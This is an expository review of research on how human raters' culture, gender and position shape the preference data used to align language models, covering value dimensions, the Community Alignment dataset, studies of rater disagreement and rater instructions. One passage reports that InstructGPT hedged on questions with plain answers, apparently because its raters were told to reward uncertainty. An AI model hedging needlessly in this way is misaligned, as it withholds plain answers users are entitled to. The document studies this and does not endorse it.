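They organised the options along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy and participation first.

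The team prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for help with public speaking or for a funny wedding toast, each with four responses from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One response was the model's default. The researchers hand-picked the other three from answers the model had written to reflect different values, choosing two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer. That dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions for about 70% of the prompts, and individualism or gender roles for the rest.

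The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples designed to represent each nation. Everyone picked one response for each of 20 prompts. Participants outside India read translations into their national language where needed, and in India half chose Hindi and half English. The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's points on each dimension.

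Scores varied widely within every country. Most were near the balanced middle, but a good number fell in each of the four corners, such as traditional and self-expressive. The five countries had similar scores overall, so whether a rater was Italian or Brazilian did little to predict which response she would pick. The two dimensions clearly separate nations in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride, but they did not separate these countries when people were choosing travel tips and writing advice.

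How much feedback differs between cultures probably depends largely on the subject. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found that when people chose morals for stories, whether the moral suited the story mattered more than whether it came from their own culture. Countries can differ more on other subjects. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Respondents in the United Kingdom and the United States were more positive than those in mainland Europe, while France, Germany and Spain did not differ from one another. The survey used five-point scales, so differences in how people use such scales may account for part of the gap.

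The 21 models varied far less than people did. The researchers gave each model the same prompts 20 times and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge, for example, whether each answer was more secular-rational than the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were secular-rational and self-expressive. The scores varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

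An often quoted result is that the models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and calculated the share of people who scored at least that high on both. For example, if the lowest model score was 0.6 on both dimensions, someone with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but someone with 0.7 and 0.4 would not. The figure does not mean that people liked 41% of the models' answers.

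The calculation leaves out every choice of the default response, which makes it less solid than it looks. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the hand-picked options and would have tilted the scores. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. When the researchers put these choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country stayed on the survival side. Including them would probably have raised the share of people who matched the models. The gap between the United States and India in how often people chose the default is one of the clearer national differences in the survey, though it could come from the style or translation of the default answers as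 well as from their values.

The other weakness is that each score is based on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts a person saw concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension. In the United States, leaving out the default responses would reduce that to about three. After three choices, someone who picked at random among the three remaining options would get a score other than the exact middle 74% of the time. Part of the spread within each country is therefore due to chance, and the spread alone does not show how many people consistently prefer traditional answers.

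The evidence that the models are alike is stronger than the evidence that people are diverse, because every model answered every prompt many times. However, the models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

### Responses that nobody offers

Similarity among the models matters because models usually write the candidate set, the answers a rater chooses from. If an answer isn't in the set, the rater can't choose it, so the reward model can't learn from that choice.

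The scoring formula shows why more data would not help. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss, and that a rater cares about how clear an answer is and how much it draws on religious faith. Her score for an answer might be:

r = a × clarity + b × faith

Only the difference between two scores counts, and for answers A and B it is:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (clarity of A − clarity of B) + b × (faith in A − faith in B)

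If neither answer mentions religion, the last term is zero whatever b is. A devout rater and one who dislikes religious language would then make the same choices, so no number of such comparisons would reveal b. Estimating b requires answers that differ in religious content. Suppose two answers are equally clear, but only one offers the comfort of her faith. A rater who picks the religious answer 73% of the time has a b of 1, and one who picks it 27% of the time has a b of −1.

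Zhang and colleagues measured how often ordinary candidate sets contain answers that express different values. They drew four answers at a time from each model, using the usual setting for random variation. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one, so a rater who preferred traditional answers could not show it on about 85% of prompts. When a user said he was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's ordinary replies began "Of course!" Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the words more than the values.

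To fix this, they asked one model for four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then avoid repeating itself, which it can't do when it writes each answer separately. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of candidate sets had a traditional answer and 53% had a survival-oriented one, though neither value was in the instruction. On the procrastination prompt, one of the new replies suggested starting the task for five minutes and another defended slow conversation as worthwhile in itself.

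The researchers then tested whether the wider sets helped a system learn. They built three versions of the data from PRISM's opening prompts. The candidates came from one model, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model asked for varied answers. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured a given value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices in four ways, then used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original Llama model. A result of 50% means training changed nothing. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama model after direct preference optimisation.

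| Value the simulated rater favoured | Candidates from one model | Candidates from 21 models | Varied candidates from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied candidate responses from one model beat ordinary ones from 21 models, so adding more models to a study like PRISM does little to widen the range of values among the responses. The varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons across methods, models and values. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples.

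The simulated rater was always consistent, and a real group of raters would probably give a system a noisier signal. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary candidate sets can hide even a perfectly consistent preference. Participants from different regions in PRISM may therefore have rated models similarly in part because the models offered them similar answers.

### The Community Alignment dataset

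Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset they have released. The table compares it with PRISM and with an older Anthropic dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
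| Each rater's choices identifiable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

The raters lived in the same five countries as the survey participants. In each conversation, they chose among four responses for two to four turns. They wrote some of the opening prompts, and the others came from a fixed list. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how a group divides over the same choice. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions rather than what they thought the company valued.

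The dataset is less representative than the survey. Even raters who worked in Hindi needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked their explanations in English. In India, 74% of raters were under 35, and in Italy 45% had at least started a graduate degree. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The team selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

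The fixed prompts also avoided politics, religion-related hatred, health and human rights, because the researchers told the model that wrote them to leave out hate speech and other sensitive subjects. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed many of the subjects cultures are most likely to disagree on. Raters could still raise these subjects in their own prompts.

Researchers have begun to reuse this work, though not to repeat the survey. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to study models tailored to individuals. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Community Alignment to see whether raters simply favoured responses that agreed with them. In 9,432 English comparisons, raters chose the more agreeable response 16.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 15.7% of the time, so agreeableness does not seem to explain their choices. But in 68% of the comparisons the two responses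 were equally agreeable. Candidates that vary in their values may hardly vary in agreeableness, in which case the data can't show much about how people respond to it.

### Whose dimensions, and whose judge?

A critic could say that Zhang and colleagues used one culture's tools to measure preferences around the world. Western political scientists chose the two dimensions, an American company's model wrote the options, and another American company's model judged the results. A devout older participant in Brazil, for example, had to choose among Llama's approximations of what a traditional person would like.

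The dimensions used to compare cultures rest on assumptions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the Inglehart-Welzel map from the average answers to ten questions in each of 88 countries. The differences between these averages may not be the main differences between two people in the same country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) drops a question for any country where too few people answered it, so two countries' positions can be based on partly different questions.

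Giving a culture a single position on a dimension can also hide contrasts within it. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) describes Chinese culture as a mixture of socialism, Confucian principles, fierce competition and meritocracy, and reports the argument that Western dimensions should depend on context, such as family or the market. A Shanghai manager who defers to her father but competes ruthlessly at work might be rated "balanced", which would be inaccurate in both settings.

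The wording that Zhang and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4o, strengthens the objection. It linked survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low trust and tolerance, and self-expression values to environmental protection and gender equality. This puts a father who wants his daughter to choose a secure job at the same end of the scale as a xenophobe. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own for 80 to 84% of the responses on the traditional dimension and 88 to 91% on the survival dimension. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the categories as the researchers do, but it is no evidence that people in Bihar or Calabria would apply them the same way.

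Zhang and colleagues make two good replies. First, they argue that a method of collecting feedback that misses even these broad, well-known differences will miss subtler ones too, though they don't claim that the dimensions cover everything people value. Second, they used the same judge to pick the preferred answers and to test what the trained models had learned. Even if the judge's idea of "traditional" is distorted, models failed to learn that idea from ordinary candidate sets and did learn it from varied ones, so the problem with ordinary candidate sets remains.

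This problem weakens the other results more. The 41% figure depends on what the judge counts as secular-rational, so it does not measure the share of humanity that chatbots serve. Researchers have also shown the benefit of varied sampling only for values they knew to look for, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this result is weaker. If a model cannot predict well what a Dalit activist or a Sicilian fisherman would say, asking it for diverse values will not produce their views.

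Before the main survey, about 200 participants in each country judged sample responses, described alternatives when none suited them, and wrote their own replies to four further prompts. The two dimensions stood out in what they wrote. This is the best evidence that the researchers did not simply impose the dimensions, but the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers had already chosen which dimensions to look for.

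Other researchers look for groups or options that do not depend on these dimensions. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) defines groups by shared identity and social ties, using 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Its options come from members' comments rather than from a model, but the votes and comments reflect only people who use Reddit. *PLURAL* (2026) uses a language model to turn each respondent's answers to international surveys in 20 countries into a prompt, a response that person would prefer and one they would reject. This adds many more outlooks to the data without recruiting new raters. But nobody has chosen between those responses, and the five-country survey gives reason to be cautious about guessing the choices, because the values that separated nations in surveys hardly separated them when people were choosing a chatbot's answers.

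## Gender differences in feedback

Raters can easily state their gender, so many feedback datasets record it, and researchers often compare women's answers with men's. Psychologists disputed a similar comparison long before anyone trained a chatbot, arguing about whether women scored lower on a scale of moral development or whether its author had built the scale around men's answers.

### Kohlberg, Gilligan and the ethic of care

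The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people to solve moral dilemmas and sorted the reasons they gave into six stages. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife, because he cannot afford it and the chemist will not lower the price. People at stage 3 reason about being good to those close to them and meeting their expectations. At stage 4 they reason about law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 about rights and universal principles.

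Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken a different way of reasoning for immaturity. She pointed out that he had derived his stages of moral development from a study of 84 boys. She also compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy looked for another way, such as a loan, and worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison. Kohlberg's scoring put Amy about a full stage below Jake. Gilligan thought Amy was working on a different problem, how the people involved could go on looking after one another. She called this an ethic of care and contrasted it with an ethic of justice.

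Later evidence does not support the idea that women score much lower. *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning* (Walker, 1984) reviewed 108 samples and found that the sexes rarely differed on Kohlberg's stages. Where adult men did score higher, they often had more schooling or better jobs than the women in the same study. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined 113 studies of care and justice reasoning. On average, women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care and men 0.19 higher on justice. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man on care about 58% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the studies that measured care found no significant difference.

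Gilligan was therefore probably wrong that women do worse on Kohlberg's scale, though she also said that the voice she described was a theme in moral reasoning and not exclusive to women. Her point about method still holds, because a scale designed around one group's best answers will rate other good answers as worse. Equal average scores don't show that the scale is fair, because a scale that gives little credit for care cannot show who reasons that way.

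Suppose a user writes that her brother has asked for money again. One answer sets out what she does and doesn't owe him, and the other asks how things stand between them and suggests she talk to him. If the guidelines define a helpful answer as one that applies clear principles, a rater who prefers the second answer will look careless, and developers who drop raters for disagreeing with a reference answer would drop her. The remaining raters would then agree closely, and the developers might take this as evidence that people share their standard.

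### Gender gaps in surveys

Large surveys of values also find small gender differences. *Sex Differences in Value Priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) compared more than 77,000 men and women in 127 samples from 70 countries. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, and women gave more to benevolence and universalism. The median gap was 0.15 standard deviations and the largest, for power, was 0.32. Gender generally explained less of the variation in people's values than age, and much less than culture.

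*Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality* (Falk and Hermle, 2018) examines the economic preferences of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Women reported more altruism, trust and willingness to return favours. Men reported more patience, willingness to take risks and readiness to punish unfair treatment. These gaps were larger in richer countries and in countries with more equality between the sexes. Falk and Hermle take this as support for the view that wealth and equal access to resources let men and women express preferences that hardship had suppressed. A rival theory attributes gender differences to social roles and predicts that the gaps should shrink as those roles become more alike.

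Two problems make this result hard to interpret. First, the countries aren't independent. The richest and most equal ones include several neighbours in northern Europe that share much of their history, so 76 countries provide far fewer than 76 separate tests. Second, the survey relied partly on self-ratings, which could be subject to Heine and colleagues' reference-group effect. If women in one country judge their own altruism against other women, and women elsewhere judge it against everybody, equal gaps in behaviour would produce unequal gaps in the survey. This objection applies less to the survey's other questions, such as choices between a certain payment and a lottery.

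A developer cannot settle this dispute, but both sides' accounts give reason not to apply a gender gap measured in one country to another. The small gaps between men's and women's general values also give little reason to expect large gaps in how they rate a chatbot.

### Three studies of raters

Studies of raters have found differences in both directions, and one has found none.

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by about ten crowdworkers from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Women rated the comments slightly less toxic than men did, by an average of 0.043, and agreed with one another a little less (0.468 against 0.494, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

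*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Dorner et al., 2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers about fairness in moderation. Each participant saw 20 pairs of comments, many of them offensive, that were alike except for the group they mentioned, such as Muslims in one and Christians in the other. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Men's odds of accepting different treatment were 1.01 times women's, so gender made practically no difference, although other characteristics did.

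| Group | Compared with | Odds of accepting different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.01 |
| Aged 38 and over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 |
| No high school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |

By these odds, older and less educated people were more likely to want both comments treated alike. (The paper's discussion of the age result reverses the two groups.) The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.68 times as high when the comments mentioned gender as when they mentioned race.

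The third study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, based on an odds ratio of 0.82 that the researchers calculated after merging their five-point scale into three categories. If half the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. Men's odds of seeing a stereotype were also lower, at 0.79 times women's.

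Differences in what people rated probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The Wikipedia comments covered everything that editors argue about. All of Ali and colleagues' prompts concerned gender, and one example asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes under an instruction to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so many of the insults were aimed at women. Lerner and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own minority group, which would fit this pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same raters both kinds of material.

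The tasks also differed. People rating a comment's toxicity judge how bad it is, whereas Lerner and colleagues asked whether two comments deserved the same treatment. A man and a woman can disagree about how insulting two jokes are and still agree that a moderator should delete both or neither. Both Lerner and colleagues and Ali and colleagues accounted for age, politics and other characteristics when they estimated the effect of gender. Binns and colleagues compared men and women directly, so the gap they found could partly reflect other differences between the men and women who signed up. They warn against drawing general conclusions about gender and offence from their results.

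### Training models on women's and men's ratings

A gap between raters matters to users only if it carries over into the trained model. Ali and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments on seven open models with one billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on different versions of the ratings, mostly with direct preference optimisation, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as 0 or 1. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

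The first experiment varied who gave the feedback and kept the number of ratings equal. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on a group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on its emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

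The gender result is what one would expect if women object to more responses. The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret, and they raise Gilligan's problem again. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher than liberals did. Yet GPT-4o-mini rated the models trained on Black and conservative participants' feedback as less emotionally aware. In a check on 50 responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that its scores match those experts' idea of emotional awareness. But if Black and White participants have different ideas of it, a model could improve by one group's standard and look worse by GPT-4o-mini's. To test this, researchers would need to have each group rate the models trained on its own feedback.

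The second experiment compared rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, against 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for yes or no. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging the five-point answers, and they dropped the neutral answers for the yes-or-no version. The experiment therefore shows what developers lose by simplifying data they already have, but not how well a model would learn from people who were asked a yes-or-no question in the first place.

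The third experiment, which compares five ways of handling disagreement between raters, is the most interesting for anyone who wants to preserve that disagreement. On average, about three people rated each response, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Use the average rating | 0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
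| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that keeping it makes models safer, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Keeping every rating gave the models about 5,500 toxicity ratings to learn from, compared with about 1,760 when using one label per response and perhaps 260 when keeping only unanimous responses. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more data. Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping everything, even though an average hides who disagreed with whom. The most common rating did little better than one person's, which is unsurprising because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random.

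In the fourth experiment, the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together and compared direct preference optimisation with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with their average. Direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, and raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly less than the gain from training on both. The two qualities are therefore hard to separate in these models, or at least in GPT-4o-mini's judgement of them. This does not show that GRPO is generally worse, because the researchers tried only one way of turning ratings into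 rewards.

Taken together, the four experiments allow a comparison that is more useful than any of them alone.

| Choice | Extra reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the most common one | 0.084 |
| Training on toxicity alone instead of both qualities | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

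In this setting, technical decisions that developers might regard as neutral changed the result more than the raters' gender did, even though all the prompts were about gender.

Balancing raters by gender does not guarantee a reward model free of gender bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Leading models preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype when it was about race or religion, but the stereotypical one when it was about gender or profession. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in an overall bias score, which made the models look neutral. Across 24 models, a higher score on a standard benchmark went with stronger avoidance of racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but not of gender stereotypes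 (−0.37). The gender bias could come from the raters, the answers they compared or the text the models were trained on before any rater was involved.

### What a gender label can predict

Even a real difference between groups may be a weak predictor of any one member's feedback. Ali and colleagues used the same scale as Binns and colleagues to measure how much members of each group agreed with one another about toxicity.

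| Group | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Black participants | 0.44 |

Women disagreed with one another a great deal, exactly as much as men did, so a few women can't speak for all women. These figures don't measure how much women and men differ, which would require comparing them with agreement across the two groups, as Davani and colleagues did for regions.

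Gender can affect a panel's decision even when it barely helps to predict an individual rating. Suppose that 52% of women and 47% of men would call a response toxic, an odds ratio of about 0.82. If half the raters are women, always guessing "not toxic" would be right 50.5% of the time, and knowing each rater's gender would raise this to only 52.5%. But a large panel of women would vote that the response was toxic, while a large panel of men would vote that it wasn't. Developers therefore have a reason to care about the make-up of the panel.

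Lerner and colleagues trained language classifiers on one group's answers at a time and tested them on each group. This shows, for example, whether the model trained on women's answers best predicts women's answers. The table reports balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Trained on answers from | Accuracy in predicting women | Accuracy in predicting men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 60.7% |
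| Men | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Everyone | 63.4% | 60.4% |

The differences between the training groups are too small to mean much. For race and age, one group's data produced the better model for both groups. For example, the model trained on people under 38 predicted people over 38 better than the model trained on people over 38 did (62.9% against 59.1%). Lerner and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of data and in how much each group disagreed may be part of the reason.

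Most of the older data that the researchers had to add to this experiment recorded only what raters thought the average American would say, so they trained the models on those guesses and left out personal opinions. Men and women who disagree with each other may still have much the same idea of public opinion, so the experiment is better evidence about whether they share that idea than about whether they share preferences.

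Binns and colleagues had found a similar pattern with toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men found toxic and 42% of those that women did. Training on women's ratings barely changed this, with classifiers catching 47% and 43%. The researchers called this unfair to women and concluded that the classifiers would wrongly flag comments that women didn't mind. On the usual definitions, their figures point to the opposite error, since the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic, and false alarms were about equally common for both.

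The smaller number of women in the sample may explain this gap. Only 29% of the workers were women, while 56% were men. For each comment, the researchers drew ten ratings at random, with replacement, from the available women, so they often counted the same few women several times. An average that depends on about three people is noisier, and so harder for a classifier to predict, than one that depends on five or six.

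The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of her group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took models that predict each rater's own labels for toxic content and added components for the rater's demographic groups. The additions did not significantly improve the predictions. By contrast, Lerner and colleagues cite a study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which information about raters' demographics greatly improved predictions of their individual judgements. The two results may be compatible, because demographic information can help when a developer knows little else about a rater but add almost nothing once the developer has a record of her ratings.

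In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) use demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. But a woman who has received threats online and one who has never used social media may have little shared experience that bears on judging a threatening comment. Where developers can ask raters about such experience, the answers may be more informative than a gender label, though whether raters feel free to answer depends on power as much as on gender.

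### Raters whom the analysis leaves out

Nearly all the gender results in this research are about women and men. Binns and colleagues excluded raters who chose "other" or gave no gender, about 16% of the workers. Lerner and colleagues left non-binary participants out of their gender analysis because they had only 12. In Aroyo and colleagues' wider analysis of the DICES data, one of the 252 raters was recorded as non-binary.

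In their statistical model, Ali and colleagues kept the 18 participants who used the pronoun "they" and found no significant difference between these participants' toxicity ratings and women's. This result is almost uninformative because the estimate was nearly four times as uncertain as the one for men. The difference would have had to be more than twice as large as the gap between women and men to be significant, so the result is not good evidence that the two groups rate toxicity alike.

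Larger samples can reveal differences that these studies would miss. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 17,280 raters, which found that LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to rate posts as toxic. Developers can use smaller samples if they recruit directly from the groups they want to study. If 1.6% of participants are non-binary, as in Ali and colleagues' study, an ordinary sample would need about 6,000 people to include 100 non-binary people. Recruiting those 100 directly would cost far less, though developers would then have to adjust their weight in any overall average.

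Quality checks can also exclude raters. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected each suspicious case by hand and excluded 31 people. The inspection was sensible because a careful rater whose views are rare in the pool would also disagree with others often.

### Combined identities

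A single label can also hide differences among the people it covers. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 for the way that several social identities can combine to produce forms of oppression that no one identity explains. A Black woman's experience of discrimination may therefore differ from that of Black men and that of White women. In statistics, the corresponding idea is an interaction. Here is a simple model of the percentage of a group that calls a response unsafe:

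percentage = a + b × (woman) + c × (second ethnic group) + d × (woman in the second ethnic group)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the rater and 0 if it doesn't. Without the last term, the predicted difference between women and men would be the same in both ethnic groups. Suppose a = 40, b = 20, c = 20 and d = −40.

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethnic group | 60% | 40% | 50% |
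| Second ethnic group | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who compared only women with men, or only the ethnic groups, would find no difference and miss a gap of 20 points between women and men within each ethnic group. Lerner and colleagues' odds of 1.01 for gender could in principle hide a pattern like this.

Researchers can look for such patterns in the DICES data, which come from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo and her colleagues had 57 women and 47 men in the United States each rate the same 350 of these conversations. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks, and a single "yes" was enough to count a conversation as unsafe.

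In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters judged this unsafe, 35 judged it safe, and the rest were unsure. Women were only slightly more likely than men to judge it unsafe (61% and 55%), but the gap by race was much larger, at 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. A panel balanced only by gender could have reached either verdict, depending on which women and men were chosen.

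Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Severe harm in a conversation affected the ratings of every ethnic group, but it affected those of Indigenous and South Asian raters most. Education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters.

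These findings are good evidence that gender differences vary between groups, but weaker evidence about any particular group. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so comparing those with and without a college education involves a handful of people. Some of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so part of the apparent effect of ethnicity may be an effect of country.

Homan and colleagues used multilevel models with partial pooling, which pulls estimates for small groups toward the overall average. This lowers the risk of mistaking one unusual person for a pattern, but it may understate how much a small group really differs. Groups shrink quickly when demographic categories are combined. Dividing the 104 American raters by five ethnic groups and two genders leaves about ten people in each combination, and adding three age groups leaves three or four.

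Lerner and colleagues met the same problem when they tested how well a model trained on everyone's answers predicted the answers of people in each combination of gender, race, age and politics. Accuracy tended to be higher for combinations with more annotators. The largest had 377. The smallest, Republican women aged 38 or over who were not White, had five, and the model's accuracy for them was 44.7%, which is worse than guessing, though the figure is unreliable with so few people. The researchers raised it to 54.8% without adding annotators, by training a separate model for each broad group, such as women or Republicans, and combining the models' votes with equal weight.

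## Power and the people who give feedback

Recruiting more raters from a small group makes that group's answers easier to predict, but the answers are useful only if they reflect what the raters think. Developers usually assume they do, regardless of who is answering or paying. But raters work for someone, and many belong to groups that other people can punish, ignore or keep poor. Power here means the ability to affect what others can do, say or hope for. It can influence feedback through the choice of raters and their instructions, what raters can safely say, whose answers developers believe, and what people have learned to want. Researchers have studied the first in data work itself. For the other three, writers on AI mostly borrow from politics and philosophy and argue that those ideas apply to raters.

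### Who answers, and who writes the instructions

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, which supplies workers to label data. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants on flagging sensitive speech, ranking answers and writing careful replies to sensitive prompts. On the first two tests, the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with a reference answer or with their own rankings. The law did not allow them to hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

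Nineteen contractors, only about half of a small team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. Critics have sometimes misreported these results. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that half of all the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and González Barman and colleagues describe almost half as American.

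Researchers and customers also influenced the feedback that the contractors gave. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

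The instructions contained value judgements. The final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but contractors could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or therapy. González Barman and colleagues report that one of the instructions' "potentially harmful" examples was a sentence saying that Stalin had good reason to think his enemies were plotting against him. A contractor who thought historians could fairly debate this was still supposed to mark it as a risk.

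Instructions to contractors can affect the finished model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with plain answers, such as what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, but they did not test the explanation.

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three.

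| Role | What the rater does | Whom to recruit | When developers may overrule her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Answers as the developers would | People who judge as the developers do | Whenever they disagree |
| Evidence | Helps to establish a fact, such as whether a reply is harmful or what a community thinks of it | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample of the community | When they have good reason to think she is mistaken |
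| Authority | Helps to decide, as a member of a panel | A random, representative group | Not merely because they disagree |

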